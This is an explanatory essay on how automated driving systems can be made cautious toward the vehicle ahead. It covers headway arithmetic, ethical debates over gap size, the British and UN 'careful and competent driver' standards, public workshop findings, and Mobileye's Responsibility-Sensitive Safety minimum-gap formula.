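# Giving self-driving systems a cautious disposition toward the vehicle ahead

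## What caution toward the vehicle ahead means in a driving system

Car following means driving behind another vehicle in the same lane and adjusting speed to it. People learn it in a few lessons and then do it mostly by habit, judging by feel how much distance to keep, how early to brake, and how much time to give up for safety. Many cars now do it by computer, and the engineers who write the software have to decide these things in advance.

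### Distances and times

The gap is the distance from the front of the following vehicle to the rear of the vehicle ahead. The gap divided by the following vehicle's speed is the time headway, which some sources call the time gap. It is the number of seconds the following vehicle needs to reach the spot where the leader's rear bumper is now. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a one-second headway is a gap of 30 metres, and a two-second headway is a gap of 60 metres. The same headway is a longer gap at higher speeds, which is why the two-second rule is given in seconds.

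Time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. If the follower holds 30 m/s while the leader has slowed to 20 m/s, a gap of 60 metres leaves six seconds. When both travel at the same speed, the gap is not closing and time to collision is undefined, however near they are. Two cars eight metres apart at 30 m/s therefore look safe on this measure, despite an alarmingly short headway of about a quarter of a second.

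Reaction time is the delay between the leader's braking and the follower's. At 30 m/s, the follower travels 30 metres for every second of it. Braking distance is how far the vehicle then travels before it stops, which is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. With firm braking of 6 m/s², a round figure for a dry road, a car needs 75 metres to stop from 30 m/s but under 19 metres from 15 m/s. One second of reaction time raises the faster car's total to 105 metres. A driver who follows at 60 metres is therefore relying on the leader to need some distance to stop too, which it usually does. This reliance fails if the leader hits something stationary or has much better brakes. Formulas for safe distance set how much of it to allow.

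### Assistance and automation

The significance of a given gap to the vehicle ahead depends on who is watching the road. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving technology into levels from 0 to 5, and the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) gives examples. Automatic emergency braking, which brakes briefly to avoid or soften an imminent forward crash, is Level 0. Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to keep a preset distance from the vehicle in front, is Level 1. A car that combines adaptive cruise control with steering that holds the lane may count as Level 2. At that level, a driver assistance system steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human must supervise it and remains responsible.

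An automated driving system performs the whole driving task, within stated conditions, without human supervision. At Level 3, available in a few models since 2021, a person must still take over when those conditions end. Level 4 vehicles do not need a person to take over, and they carry passengers in cities including Phoenix, Los Angeles and Atlanta. Nobody sells a Level 5 vehicle, which would drive everywhere. An assistance system must keep a gap that gives the supervising human time to notice a fault and act on it. A Level 4 system has no human supervisor, so the only safety margin is the one the software keeps.

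In simple adaptive cruise control, a radar or camera measures the gap to the vehicle ahead, and a controller slows the car if the gap is smaller than the preset one. An automated driving system has more stages. Perception software merges the sensor readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction software projects each object's motion a short time ahead, often as a range of possibilities. A planner then scores possible manoeuvres with a cost function, which adds up penalties for such things as risk and lost progress, and selects the one with the lowest total. A controller converts the start of that plan into motor and brake commands, and the cycle repeats a fraction of a second later. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) built a planner of this kind in simulation, and it predicts two seconds ahead in their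 worked examples. Engineers can add caution at several of these points, through a larger preset gap, a wider range of predictions or a heavier penalty on risk.

### Why the size of a gap is a moral question

When a car follows another all the way into town, cutting its headway from two seconds to one moves it 30 metres forward at motorway speed. The only direct gain to its occupants is arriving one second sooner. The indirect gains are that fewer drivers cut into the shorter gap and that a lane of tightly spaced cars carries more traffic, which helps the people behind. The occupants bear some of the crash risk, as do the people behind when late braking turns into hard braking. The people in the vehicle ahead also bear some of it, although they gain nothing from the shorter gap and had no say in it.

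In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, Goodall (2016) lists headway among the everyday driving choices that have an ethical side, along with lane position and the room a car leaves a pedestrian. Each choice carries a small risk of a crash, and because every car running the same software makes it the same way, a small imbalance in risk adds up to real crashes. Goodall recommends risk management, which multiplies how bad an event would be by how likely it is. His example, from a Google patent, is a car waiting behind a large truck that hides the traffic light. The car could move left for a better view. Being struck from behind in the left lane has a magnitude of 10,000 and a probability of 0.03 per cent, for a penalty of 3. Losing the camera's present view has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10 per cent, for a penalty of 1. Goodall notes that the numbers are only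 illustrative, but somebody has to pick numbers like them, and doing so puts injury and information on one scale.

Travel time can also be weighed against safety. Goodall cites the US Department of Transportation's recommended values at the time, which were $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of one person's travel time. At those rates, preventing a death is worth as much as saving roughly 2.5 billion seconds of travel time. If an extra second of headway delayed each traveller by exactly one second, it would break even by preventing one death in 2.5 billion personal journeys. This calculation leaves out congestion, cut-ins and non-fatal injuries, and one may well doubt that billions of unnoticed seconds add up to anything comparable with a life. Still, it shows how small a safety benefit would justify the extra headway if delay were the only drawback.

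Totals also don't show who is harmed, a problem Goodall raises with his own method. Suppose engineers program a car to keep a longer headway behind the vehicles, usually heavy ones, that do unusual damage in a collision. Over time, a larger share of crashes would involve small, cheap cars. If poorer people mostly own those cars, a rule meant purely for safety would look discriminatory.

*Never Mind the Trolley* (Himmelreich 2018) makes the best-known case for attending to routine driving decisions. Its examples are pedestrian crossings with poor visibility and left turns across traffic, but its two main reasons also apply to following another vehicle. The first is that a person told to slow down knows roughly what to do, whereas a program needs a specific number, and the right number depends on who is behind, the visibility and the type of street. Copying human drivers does not solve this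 problem because their habits contain prejudice. Himmelreich cites studies in which drivers' yielding to pedestrians varied with age, race and income. The second reason is that one person's habit of driving close makes little difference overall, but the same habit in software becomes a policy for every car that runs it, imposing a trade-off between safety and mobility on people who never agreed to it.

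Himmelreich argued against the dominance of trolley cases, in which a crash is unavoidable and the car must choose whom to harm. He doubts that such cases fit real vehicles, since a car with enough control to choose its victim will often have enough control to avoid the crash. The industry also seems uninterested in them. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) cites a review of manufacturers' reports by Martinho and colleagues that found mentions of "edge cases" but none of trolley problems. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, also holds that other design choices matter far more morally.

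Rarity alone is a weak reason to dismiss trolley cases, though, and Himmelreich rejects it. Rare cases eventually happen, and the software will do something when they do. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* illustrates that even if only one trolley case occurred per 12 billion miles, the roughly 12 trillion miles driven worldwide each year would produce about a thousand. By contrast, a car in traffic follows another vehicle for much of any journey, and the gap it keeps distributes risk the whole time.

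Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, gives the fullest reply. He compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law, which describes how real gases behave even though no gas is ideal. Trolley cases likewise isolate the features that make an act right or wrong, such as the difference between killing and letting die. A planner can account for the uncertainty of real driving by weighting outcomes according to their likelihood, but somebody must first decide how bad each outcome is. For a following car, that would include deciding whether hitting the leader is worse than being hit from behind after braking early. Himmelreich also argues that values in traffic are a matter for political compromise. Keeling agrees that public acceptance is necessary but argues that a collective choice can still be immoral. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms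 for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reviews the debate and finds the comparison useful either way, if only because listing the differences shows what matters on real roads. These arguments don't refute Himmelreich's positive claim, because even if trolley cases help to set the penalties, a car still applies them mostly in ordinary traffic.

*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) classes the standard safety tests, including braking by the vehicle ahead and cut-ins, as ethically straightforward because everyone gains when the car avoids a collision. That seems right about the emergency, but it is less convincing about the minutes before, when the car was keeping a particular gap and the interests of the people involved still conflicted. The paper's own case study begins as car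 following. A passenger is hurrying to a meeting, the car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed, and solid double lines forbid overtaking. The 18 experts interviewed for the study consistently put safety first, were flexible about the rule, and weighed efficiency and comfort against the rest. This case is not ethically straightforward, and it requires the car to keep some distance from the cyclist while it waits.

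### A setting, a disposition, and care

People who call a driving system cautious may mean that it has a distance setting, that it has a cautious disposition, or that it cares about the people ahead. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the next.

It is easy to find out what a distance setting does. The owner's manual describes it, and a tester can confirm it by following a car at a steady speed and measuring the headway at each position of the switch.

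A cautious disposition is a stable tendency to keep larger margins and respond earlier across situations, not only at one setting. Dagan (2019), in *How designing an AV safety model enabled better safety solutions*, writing as an executive of the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, describes careful driving as an unwritten social contract to keep a safe distance, take care when visibility is poor, and give up the right of way if others claim it. He concedes that the contract defines none of these terms, and he is promoting his company's product as the remedy. Still, his list suggests testing whether a system with a long headway also brakes early and gently when the vehicle ahead slows, reopens the gap after a cut-in, and lengthens its headway in rain. On a wet road where braking manages only 4 m/s², the braking distance from 30 m/s rises from 75 metres to over 112, so a system that holds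 exactly a two-second headway in both conditions is arguably less cautious on the wet road.

A system could pass all of these tests with separate rules for rain, cut-ins, and so on. It would differ from a system with a cautious disposition only in situations that no rule covered, such as a badly tied mattress on the roof of the car ahead. So the evidence for a disposition has to include some conditions the engineers did not tune the system for.

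Care for the people ahead is harder to detect, because a follower that avoids hitting them protects its own occupants by the same act. The two motives come apart when the vehicles are unequal. A planner that counts only its own occupants' danger has reason to hang back from a heavy truck and can afford to sit close behind a motorcycle, which would do it little damage. A planner that gives weight to the people in front should leave the motorcyclist more room than its own safety requires. (Trucks also block the view, so a fair comparison would have to keep visibility equal.)

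Tolksdorf and colleagues show that driving software can give weight to other road users' risk. They define risk as expected collision severity and let their planner minimise it from its own perspective, from other road users' perspectives, or as an average of the two. The perspectives differ because a crash may hurt one party more, and because one party may see the other badly. In 683 simulated scenarios at junctions, merges and on a highway, the planner that used the average accepted 7 to 9 per cent more risk for its own vehicle than the one that considered only its own perspective, and each other road user's risk fell by 8 to 22 per cent. The planner that considered only other people's risk had the highest total risk because it accepted so much for its own vehicle. The other vehicles in these simulations never reacted, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain those vehicles were about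 the automated one, so the percentages do not predict results on real roads. Design records can also provide evidence of how a system weighs people's interests. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) proposes building an explicit hierarchy of stakeholders' values into the system, which would let an outsider check the ranking.

On one view, once a system passes every test of this sort, there is no further fact about whether it has the value or only acts as if it did. To hold a value, on this view, is to give it weight reliably, keep to it when that means giving up something else, and adjust when the reasons change. We judge other people on the same evidence, because we cannot inspect their feelings. The interviews by Suryana and colleagues rest on a similar standard, the "tracking condition", which requires a machine's behaviour to follow the relevant human reasons and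 does not cover inner experience. But it attributes the values to the humans, so someone could accept it and still deny that the car has any. Keeling's distinction between what makes an act right and the procedure that produces it also supports the view, since a car can leave a motorcyclist the right amount of room without deliberating about motorcyclists.

The opposing view holds that a system cannot value anything unless it can feel. Its proponents argue that someone who has been hurt understands what a collision would do to the family in the car ahead, while a planner only ranks outcomes by a severity score. Some add that a driver who nearly hits somebody may feel remorse and drive differently afterwards, whereas engineers can produce the same change in a car by adjusting a parameter. Road tests cannot settle the disagreement, because these proponents can accept any result and still deny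 that the car values anything. It might help to find a task that humans cannot do without feeling, and then see whether a machine can do it. Keeping a distance is a poor candidate, since a radar and a simple controller can do it and hardly anyone thinks they care about the people ahead.

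## Choosing a standard of careful driving

Engineers who want a car to follow carefully first need to decide what careful following is. They can measure what drivers do, look up what manuals advise, check what the police fine, or ask the public. The distances from these sources differ by a factor of more than three on a dry road. The standard that Britain and the United Nations have chosen for automated vehicles does not specify a distance.

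### Distances in use

Drivers in heavy traffic follow more closely than the two-second rule allows. A full but moving motorway lane carries roughly 2,000 vehicles an hour, or one every 1.8 seconds, measured from front bumper to front bumper. At 30 m/s, a 4.5-metre car takes up 0.15 seconds of that, which leaves an average gap of about 1.65 seconds. The typical gap is shorter, because a few drivers who stay far back raise the average. Most of the others follow at between one and two seconds, and some at less than one. If everyone kept a gap of exactly two seconds, the lane could carry only about 1,670 vehicles an hour.

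Driving manuals recommend longer gaps. Many American manuals teach three seconds. The Highway Code, Britain's official guide to the rules of the road, advises at least two seconds on fast roads, at least twice that in the wet, and up to ten times as much on ice. It also has a stricter rule against getting closer than the overall stopping distance. It lists that distance as 96 metres at 70 mph, and the same formula gives about 89 metres at 30 m/s. A two-second gap at 30 m/s is 60 metres, about 29 metres too short under the stricter rule.

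Drivers in Germany learn a rule of thumb called "half the speedometer", which is to follow at a distance in metres equal to half their speed in km/h. At 108 km/h, that is 54 metres, or 1.8 seconds. Above 80 km/h, fines for following too closely start at half the recommended distance, or 0.9 seconds.

| Standard | Headway | Gap at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Germany: fines begin below this | 0.9 s | 27 m |
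| Average in a full motorway lane | about 1.65 s | about 50 m |
| Germany: half the speedometer | 1.8 s | 54 m |
| Highway Code: two-second rule, dry road | 2 s | 60 m |
| Highway Code: overall stopping distance, dry road | about 3 s | about 89 m |
| Three-second rule | 3 s | 90 m |
| Highway Code: wet road | at least 4 s | at least 120 m |
| "Careful and competent" driver, in British and UN rules | no figure | no figure |
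| Members of the public, in British workshops | no figure ("leaves space") | no figure |

The German threshold is a poor target because it marks the point where punishment starts. Respondents to a British call for evidence, summarised in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), cited 1.6 seconds as the time that courts consider reasonable for a driver to notice a hazard and respond. If both cars brake equally hard until they stop, the follower avoids a crash only when the reaction time is shorter than the headway. A driver who needs 1.6 seconds would therefore hit the leader at the German threshold of 0.9 seconds. At the average headway in a full lane, the same driver would stop a metre and a half short of the leader, with almost no room for error. Following the two-second rule, the driver would stop 12 metres short, which leaves some room for a slower reaction.

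### The careful and competent driver in law

British law has no equivalent of the German figure. A person drives carelessly if their driving falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver, and dangerously if it falls far below that and such a driver would see the obvious danger. A court can convict a tailgater under this test without specifying the right distance. The court judges one journey after the event, using evidence about the speed, the weather and the traffic, whereas software needs the distance beforehand. Some respondents to the call for evidence complained that, because courts judge each case separately, case law sets no absolute standard for careless or dangerous driving, and so none for careful driving.

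Parliament nevertheless made the same hypothetical driver the standard in its law on driverless cars. Under section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary must write a statement of safety principles for judging whether a vehicle can travel autonomously and safely. The principles have two aims. The first is that authorised vehicles should be as safe as a careful and competent human driver, or safer (the Act's words are "equivalent to, or higher than"). The second is that Britain's roads should be safer with the vehicles than without them.

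Automated cars exactly as safe as careful drivers would not make the roads safer if they replaced only journeys that careful drivers would have made. The improvement has to come from replacing the journeys of people who are tired, drunk, distracted or just average drivers.

The first statement takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it. A later revision takes effect after 40 days unless either House objects. A future government could therefore change the details with less debate, but it would still have to pursue the two aims. The official text of the Act lists section 2 as not yet in force.

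### What the government proposed in 2026

The words "or higher than" left ministers a choice, and officials had been considering the options for years. The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (June 2026) describes three options that the Law Commissions, the official law-reform bodies, had put forward. The standard could require a vehicle to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded to the Commissions wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. When a previous government proposed the competent and careful standard, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it.

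The fault-based option would have had odd results for car following. A driver who runs into the back of another vehicle is usually at fault, so a car that must never cause such a crash would need to keep a long gap. But insurers usually don't blame a car that brakes early and hard and gets hit from behind, so it could meet the standard while passing some of its risk to the people behind.

The Department chose a standard "equivalent to" that of a careful and competent driver, rather than "higher than" it. It argued that such a driver already does better than the average, which includes people who are impaired or distracted and skilled people who don't always take care. Nobody had defined a higher standard, and respondents who tried mostly listed behaviour that others had listed under careful and competent. A tougher British standard would also add to the international requirements and delay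 vehicles that might save lives.

The Department cites Waymo, the American robotaxi company, as evidence that automated vehicles can be safer than the average human driver. Waymo reported 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, and an insurance study using its data found 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles. The comparison is mostly with drivers in general, so the figures are more relevant to the Act's second aim than to its first. The Department acknowledges that they also come from one company in American cities.

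The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA), a safety charity, agreed with the Department that the careful and competent standard is above average, but wanted automated vehicles to exceed it. Its response to the call for evidence, *Automated vehicles* (2025), described the careful and competent driver as "a floor, not a ceiling", on the grounds that even good drivers have lapses and a machine with constant attention should not.

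### Behaviours in place of numbers

To define careful and competent driving, the Department sorted the behaviour people had named into five themes: controlling the vehicle, dealing with hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to conditions. It added two matters specific to automated vehicles: staying within the limits of the design and suiting the territory. This produced ten draft principles.

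Several of the principles bear on the gap to the vehicle ahead. A vehicle should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code (Principle 1), predict hazards and respond in good time (Principle 3), maintain safe margins as the road and weather change (Principle 4), and behave in ways that others understand (Principle 5). It should also seek to minimise risk to its occupants and other road users, without a disproportionate increase for any group (Principle 6). A system that kept well back from lorries but close behind motorcycles would struggle to meet Principle 6. Under Principle 7, a vehicle should be considerate around the people most at risk, including motorcyclists. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, the lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne object that being "considerate around" such people sounds weaker than driving carefully and competently. Their firm asked for stronger wording.

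None of the principles specifies a following distance. Principle 1 comes closest, through the Highway Code, but the Code contains both a two-second rule and a stopping-distance rule. A car that keeps 60 metres at 30 m/s satisfies only the two-second rule, so an examiner would have to decide which rule to apply.

Under Principle 10, any human driving data a developer uses should represent British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow traffic rules. If "traffic rules" includes the advice on gaps, the sample excludes most drivers in a full motorway lane, which the drafters may not have intended. The developer then can't use those drivers' headways as a model, and the car learns to keep a two-second gap. If the term covers only what the police enforce, those drivers stay in the sample and the car learns to keep a gap of about one and a half seconds.

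Some people had suggested a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department rejected it for practical reasons. Serious crashes are rare, British fleets will be small for some time, some police figures are unreliable, and a vehicle not yet allowed on the road has no collision record there. These are good reasons not to require a crash rate in advance, but they don't apply to a minimum headway, which a tester can measure on a track in an afternoon. A better objection to a minimum headway is that engineers might design only to meet that number, so that a car keeps the same two-second gap on wet roads as on dry ones. An examiner applying Principle 4 would catch this if the tests included driving in the rain.

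Other authorities are also developing ways to test for careful driving. Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have adapted the framework for assessing driving examiners into a set of competencies for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority proposes to define the careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* reports that the US road-safety regulator is planning a list of "behavioral competencies" with tests, and that its head wants manufacturers to know with certainty whether they have passed. The British draft offers much less certainty. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the industry association techUK supports the standard and the use of behaviours, but asks for further guidance on applying them.

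The ten principles are still a draft. The consultation on them closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. In October, techUK reported that the Department had yet to analyse the responses and Parliament had yet to approve a final statement.

### The United Nations regulation

The new UN regulation on automated driving systems reverses the order of the two adjectives. As quoted in the British consultation paper, it requires a system to deliver safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a companion draft from January 2026 that also requires the system to be free from unreasonable safety risk.

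A UN forum adopted the regulation in June 2026. UN News (2026) summarised the standard as that of "a competent human driver", omitting the word "careful". The omission matters in car following because a competent driver can still follow too closely. UN News expected the regulation to take effect in about a month. However, the United Nations (2026) received the text on 28 July, and according to its treaty notice, countries have six months to object before the regulation counts as adopted. The British government expects it to enter into force in early 2027.

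Like the British draft, the general standard does not specify a following distance. Manufacturers must use simulations, track tests and road trials to argue that their system drives as well as a careful driver would, but they still have to decide how far back that driver would stay.

### What members of the public mean by careful

The government also asked people what they understood by the phrase. For the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), the research consultancies DG Cities and Reed Mobility ran six workshops in Leicester (urban), Stirling (semi-urban) and the villages around Acle in Norfolk (rural). Each place had one workshop for drivers and one for people who don't drive. Of the 84 participants, 45 were drivers. Participants watched a video about automated vehicles, questioned an expert, sorted driving scenarios and ranked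 kinds of evidence, and they filled in surveys before and after.

When researchers asked people what makes a driver careful, they described how the driver behaves and hardly mentioned crash statistics until the researchers raised them. Non-drivers in Leicester said a careful driver is calm and observant, leaves space, checks the blind spots and stays off the phone. Rural non-drivers listed patience, anticipation and braking in plenty of time. Rural drivers mentioned leaving more than enough space when passing others, and drivers in Stirling used the words "patient", "disciplined" and "nice".

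On this account, carefulness is more like a disposition than a distance setting, and it includes consideration for other people. Some of the non-drivers in Stirling said the benchmark had to make them feel responsible for others on the road.

People disagreed about how careful driving differs from competent driving. Rural drivers associated "careful" with attitude and "competent" with knowledge and following the rules, whereas RoSPA treats following the rules as part of being careful. One driver in Stirling wondered whether passing the driving test makes a person competent without making them careful. Drivers in Leicester thought that a driver can be too careful, and that competence includes knowing how careful to be.

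Expectations for automated vehicles also conflicted. Non-drivers in Stirling wanted them to brake well in time and to go slower than human drivers, because they seemed unpredictable. Rural drivers didn't want them to be so cautious that they frustrated everyone else, and some thought that rigid obedience to the Highway Code might provoke other people to drive unsafely. Rural non-drivers wanted them to follow the Code without deviation. A car that kept its full stopping distance on a busy road would please the rural non-drivers but annoy the rural drivers.

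The share of those surveyed who thought the benchmark a reasonable standard for automated vehicles rose from 38 per cent before the workshops to 73 per cent afterwards. The share who agreed that one standard could apply to both people and machines rose from about 55 to 89 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that their sample was not representative, but the bigger difficulty is that many people's understanding of the benchmark changed during the study. They first took "careful and competent" to mean roughly average, and became more favourable once the researchers had shown them a graph that placed it well above average, as a "golden standard".

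The researchers then recommended criteria that would equate the benchmark with the very best drivers. In its consultation paper, the Department claims only that a careful and competent driver is better than the average driver, in an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers. A driver could be much better than that average and still be far from the best. One participant wanted automated vehicles to beat the top 5 per cent of drivers, while another thought that half of all drivers are already careful and competent. So the 73 per cent is good evidence that people will accept a high standard, but weaker evidence that they accept the one in the draft.

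Driving experience also affected the answers. Most drivers thought that most drivers were careful and competent, but none of the urban non-drivers did. Seeing the number of deaths and serious injuries mainly confirmed what people already believed, as one side thought it was small for so much driving and the other thought it was large. When the researchers described a crash, participants rarely accepted any excuse and said that a careful and competent driver would have avoided it.

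### Average, ideal or agreed

Waymo researchers have tried to describe good driving more directly. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar et al., 2025) approaches it through the behaviour that people expect of automated and human-driven vehicles. "Expect" can mean to predict what a driver will do or to think that a driver should do it, and a standard based on the average uses the first meaning. A driver on a busy motorway predicts that the car behind will be about a second and a half away, but may well think that it should keep further back.

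One argument for using average driving as the standard is that other people already know how to drive around it and roadside detectors can measure it. But the standard depends on what is being averaged. The average crash rate includes the worst drivers, while the average headway comes mostly from sober, attentive people who still follow too closely. A robotaxi that never gets distracted could therefore follow at 1.65 seconds and crash less than the average driver, but still follow too closely by the Highway Code's standard. Most workshop participants found the average driver unacceptable as a benchmark. One rural driver pointed out that they already trust such drivers when taking public transport. That is a fair point, though bus passengers accept the risk because they have no better driver available, not because they think the level of risk is right.

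A standard can also use the whole spread of human driving. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, graded test cases for cut-ins by comparing the braking each case required with the braking of human drivers. They also sorted a system's behaviour into five categories from aggressive to ultra-conservative. When they tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in simulated city traffic, it passed all 40 car-following cases without a collision. They rated it ultra-conservative in every case, both when cruising behind the leader and when slowing down.

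Yet Autoware failed eight of the 14 competencies and crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as the average human driver. Its caution behind a leading vehicle did not indicate how it would handle pedestrians or oncoming cars. This is a reason for concern about the British approach, which relies on careful behaviour adding up to safe outcomes. That may work, but only if examiners test behaviour in all driving tasks. Comparing a car with the range of human drivers can also show that it is more cautious than nearly all of them, but not whether it should be.

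An ideal standard starts from a driver who is never tired or distracted. Engineers can model such a driver and compare a system's responses with the model's, as Waymo does. One workshop participant, who had taught driving for 22 years, proposed an experienced instructor as the standard, and others liked the advanced driving test. But even a perfectly alert driver has to choose between a gap of 60 metres and one of 90, and the choice depends on how much delay a small reduction in risk is worth.

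Automated cars can react faster than people, which makes the choice harder. A careful driver who needs 1.6 seconds to react and keeps a two-second headway has a margin of 0.4 seconds. An automated car that reacts in half a second could keep the same margin at a headway of 0.9 seconds, the point at which German fines begin. It is unclear whether that car is as careful as the human driver, because its margin is the same, or much less careful, because it is 33 metres closer to the vehicle ahead.

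Some of the rural drivers discussed whether the Highway Code's stopping distances needed a review in light of new technology. The argument for a shorter gap is that it would fit more cars on the road at the same calculated risk. But that calculation depends on the car detecting that the leader is braking, judging its speed correctly and having brakes as good as the leader's, and a longer gap protects people when any of that fails. People in the car ahead also can't know how fast the car behind them reacts. The workshop participants expected automated vehicles to have quick reactions and all-round vision on top of careful and competent driving. On that view, an automated vehicle should keep a careful driver's distance, with its quick reactions adding to the safety margin. That seems to me the right reading of "equivalent", at least until automated vehicles have a long record.

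A simple calculation can test the Department's worry about delay. RoSPA reports 1,624 road deaths in Great Britain in 2023. Suppose automated vehicles did one per cent of the driving, replacing journeys that would have led to about 16 of those deaths. A standard that halved those 16 deaths would save eight lives a year, and a stricter one that cut them by three-quarters would save twelve. If the stricter standard took a year longer to meet, the delay would lead to eight more deaths, which the extra four lives saved each year would offset after two years. The stricter standard can therefore be worth a short delay but may not be worth a long one. The worry hardly applies to following distance, because lengthening a headway from 1.65 seconds to two means changing a setting, which need not delay any vehicle.

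The remaining option is to let the public decide after hearing the evidence. This would give a say to the people who bear the risk, including those who never chose to share a road with the software. Relying on passengers' preferences would leave out everyone in the car ahead. The British workshops were right to hold separate sessions for non-drivers, because they viewed ordinary driving much more negatively than drivers did. Public agreement would give a regulator a reason to choose one defensible following distance over another, though it would not make the standard right, as Keeling argued about collective choices in general.

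The workshops could not supply that reason, because nobody asked the participants to choose a distance. "Leaves space" describes every row of the table from 1.8 seconds upwards, and perhaps the average too. To get a usable answer, researchers would have to show people the same stretch of motorway at headways of 0.9, 1.65, two and three seconds, filmed from both the front and rear cars. They would also have to explain how each gap affects crash risk and journey times. Participants in Leicester said of video evidence that "seeing is believing", so they might be willing to try this exercise.

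## Writing caution as a minimum following distance

Software that follows another car needs a specific distance to keep, because "leaves space" is too vague to act on. Engineers can calculate that distance once they state what they assume about the two vehicles.

The best-known calculation comes from Mobileye, the supplier whose executive described careful driving as an unwritten social contract. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which expresses five common-sense rules mathematically. The first is not to hit someone from behind. The others cover cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and avoiding crashes that others initiate. They present RSS as an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others.

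They wanted an interpretation that agreed with human judgement, let a car keep up with traffic, and allowed a proof that the car obeys it. They wanted a proof because test driving would take too long. By their estimate, a fleet would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show a rate of one death per billion hours, and any change to the planning software would mean driving them again.

### The formula, term by term

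The car-following rule covers one event, in which the vehicle ahead (the leader) brakes as hard as it ever will, the follower responds after a short delay, and both brake to a stop. The minimum gap is the smallest that lets the follower stop without touching the leader. The follower's speed is v and the leader's is u, both in metres per second. The calculation also uses four other numbers.

The follower's reaction time, t, comes first. The car covers a distance of vt before its brakes begin to work.

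The follower might also be speeding up when the leader brakes, and would keep accelerating until it responds. RSS assumes it does so at a, the greatest acceleration the car would use. This adds ½at² to the distance and raises the speed to v + at by the time braking starts. The higher speed matters more than the extra distance, because braking distance depends on the square of speed.

The next quantity is the follower's assured braking, b, the deceleration it is guaranteed to reach or exceed. A car that can brake at 9 m/s² in good conditions may have an assured braking of only 6 m/s². From its increased speed of v + at, the follower needs a distance of (v + at)²/2b to stop.

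The last number is the leader's hardest braking, B. The leader doesn't stop on the spot, and the u²/2B metres it covers while braking are available to the follower too. The formula therefore subtracts them:

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/2b − u²/2B

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

The formula compares only where the two cars stop, so the proof must show that they can't collide before then. It assumes that the leader brakes harder than the follower. Once their speeds are equal, the leader is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

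Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, the follower reacts in 0.5 seconds and might be accelerating at 2 m/s² during that time, and the leader brakes at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the follower covers 15.25 metres and reaches 31 m/s before it brakes, and the leader stops in 56.25 metres. If the follower can always brake at 6 m/s² or more, it needs at most another 80.1 metres to stop, so the minimum gap is 15.25 + 80.1 − 56.25, or about 39 metres, a headway of 1.3 seconds. The minimum rises to 79 metres (2.6 seconds) if the follower's guaranteed braking is only 4 m/s², and falls to 19 metres (0.6 seconds) if it is 8 m/s².

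### What the car must do when the gap is too small

Under RSS, the situation is dangerous as soon as the gap drops below the minimum, even if a crash is not imminent. During its reaction time, the follower may still accelerate at up to a. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. The leader must not brake harder than B while the gap is unsafe.

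The proof follows a journey step by step. The follower starts with a safe gap. Whenever the gap becomes too small, the required response either restores it or brings the car to a stop, and the minimum gap is large enough to prevent a crash in the meantime. The next time the gap becomes too small, the car has again started from a safe gap, so the same argument applies however long the journey is. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checks the reasoning with KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of moving systems, and establishes that the following-distance rule is safe and optimal under its assumptions. The project also turned the model into Python code and tested it in simulation, where monitors checked for differences between the simulated cars and the model.

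A car can run this check alongside an ordinary planner. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes an arrangement in which a complex controller normally drives the car while a decision module monitors the gap. If the gap falls below the minimum, the module switches control to a simple backup that carries out the required response, then returns control to the main controller once the gap is comfortably safe. Engineers can then prove the backup is safe without understanding everything the main controller might do. *Vision Zero* (2019), a follow-up by the Mobileye researchers, adapts the idea to driver assistance, where the system brakes more gently to keep a human driver out of dangerous situations.

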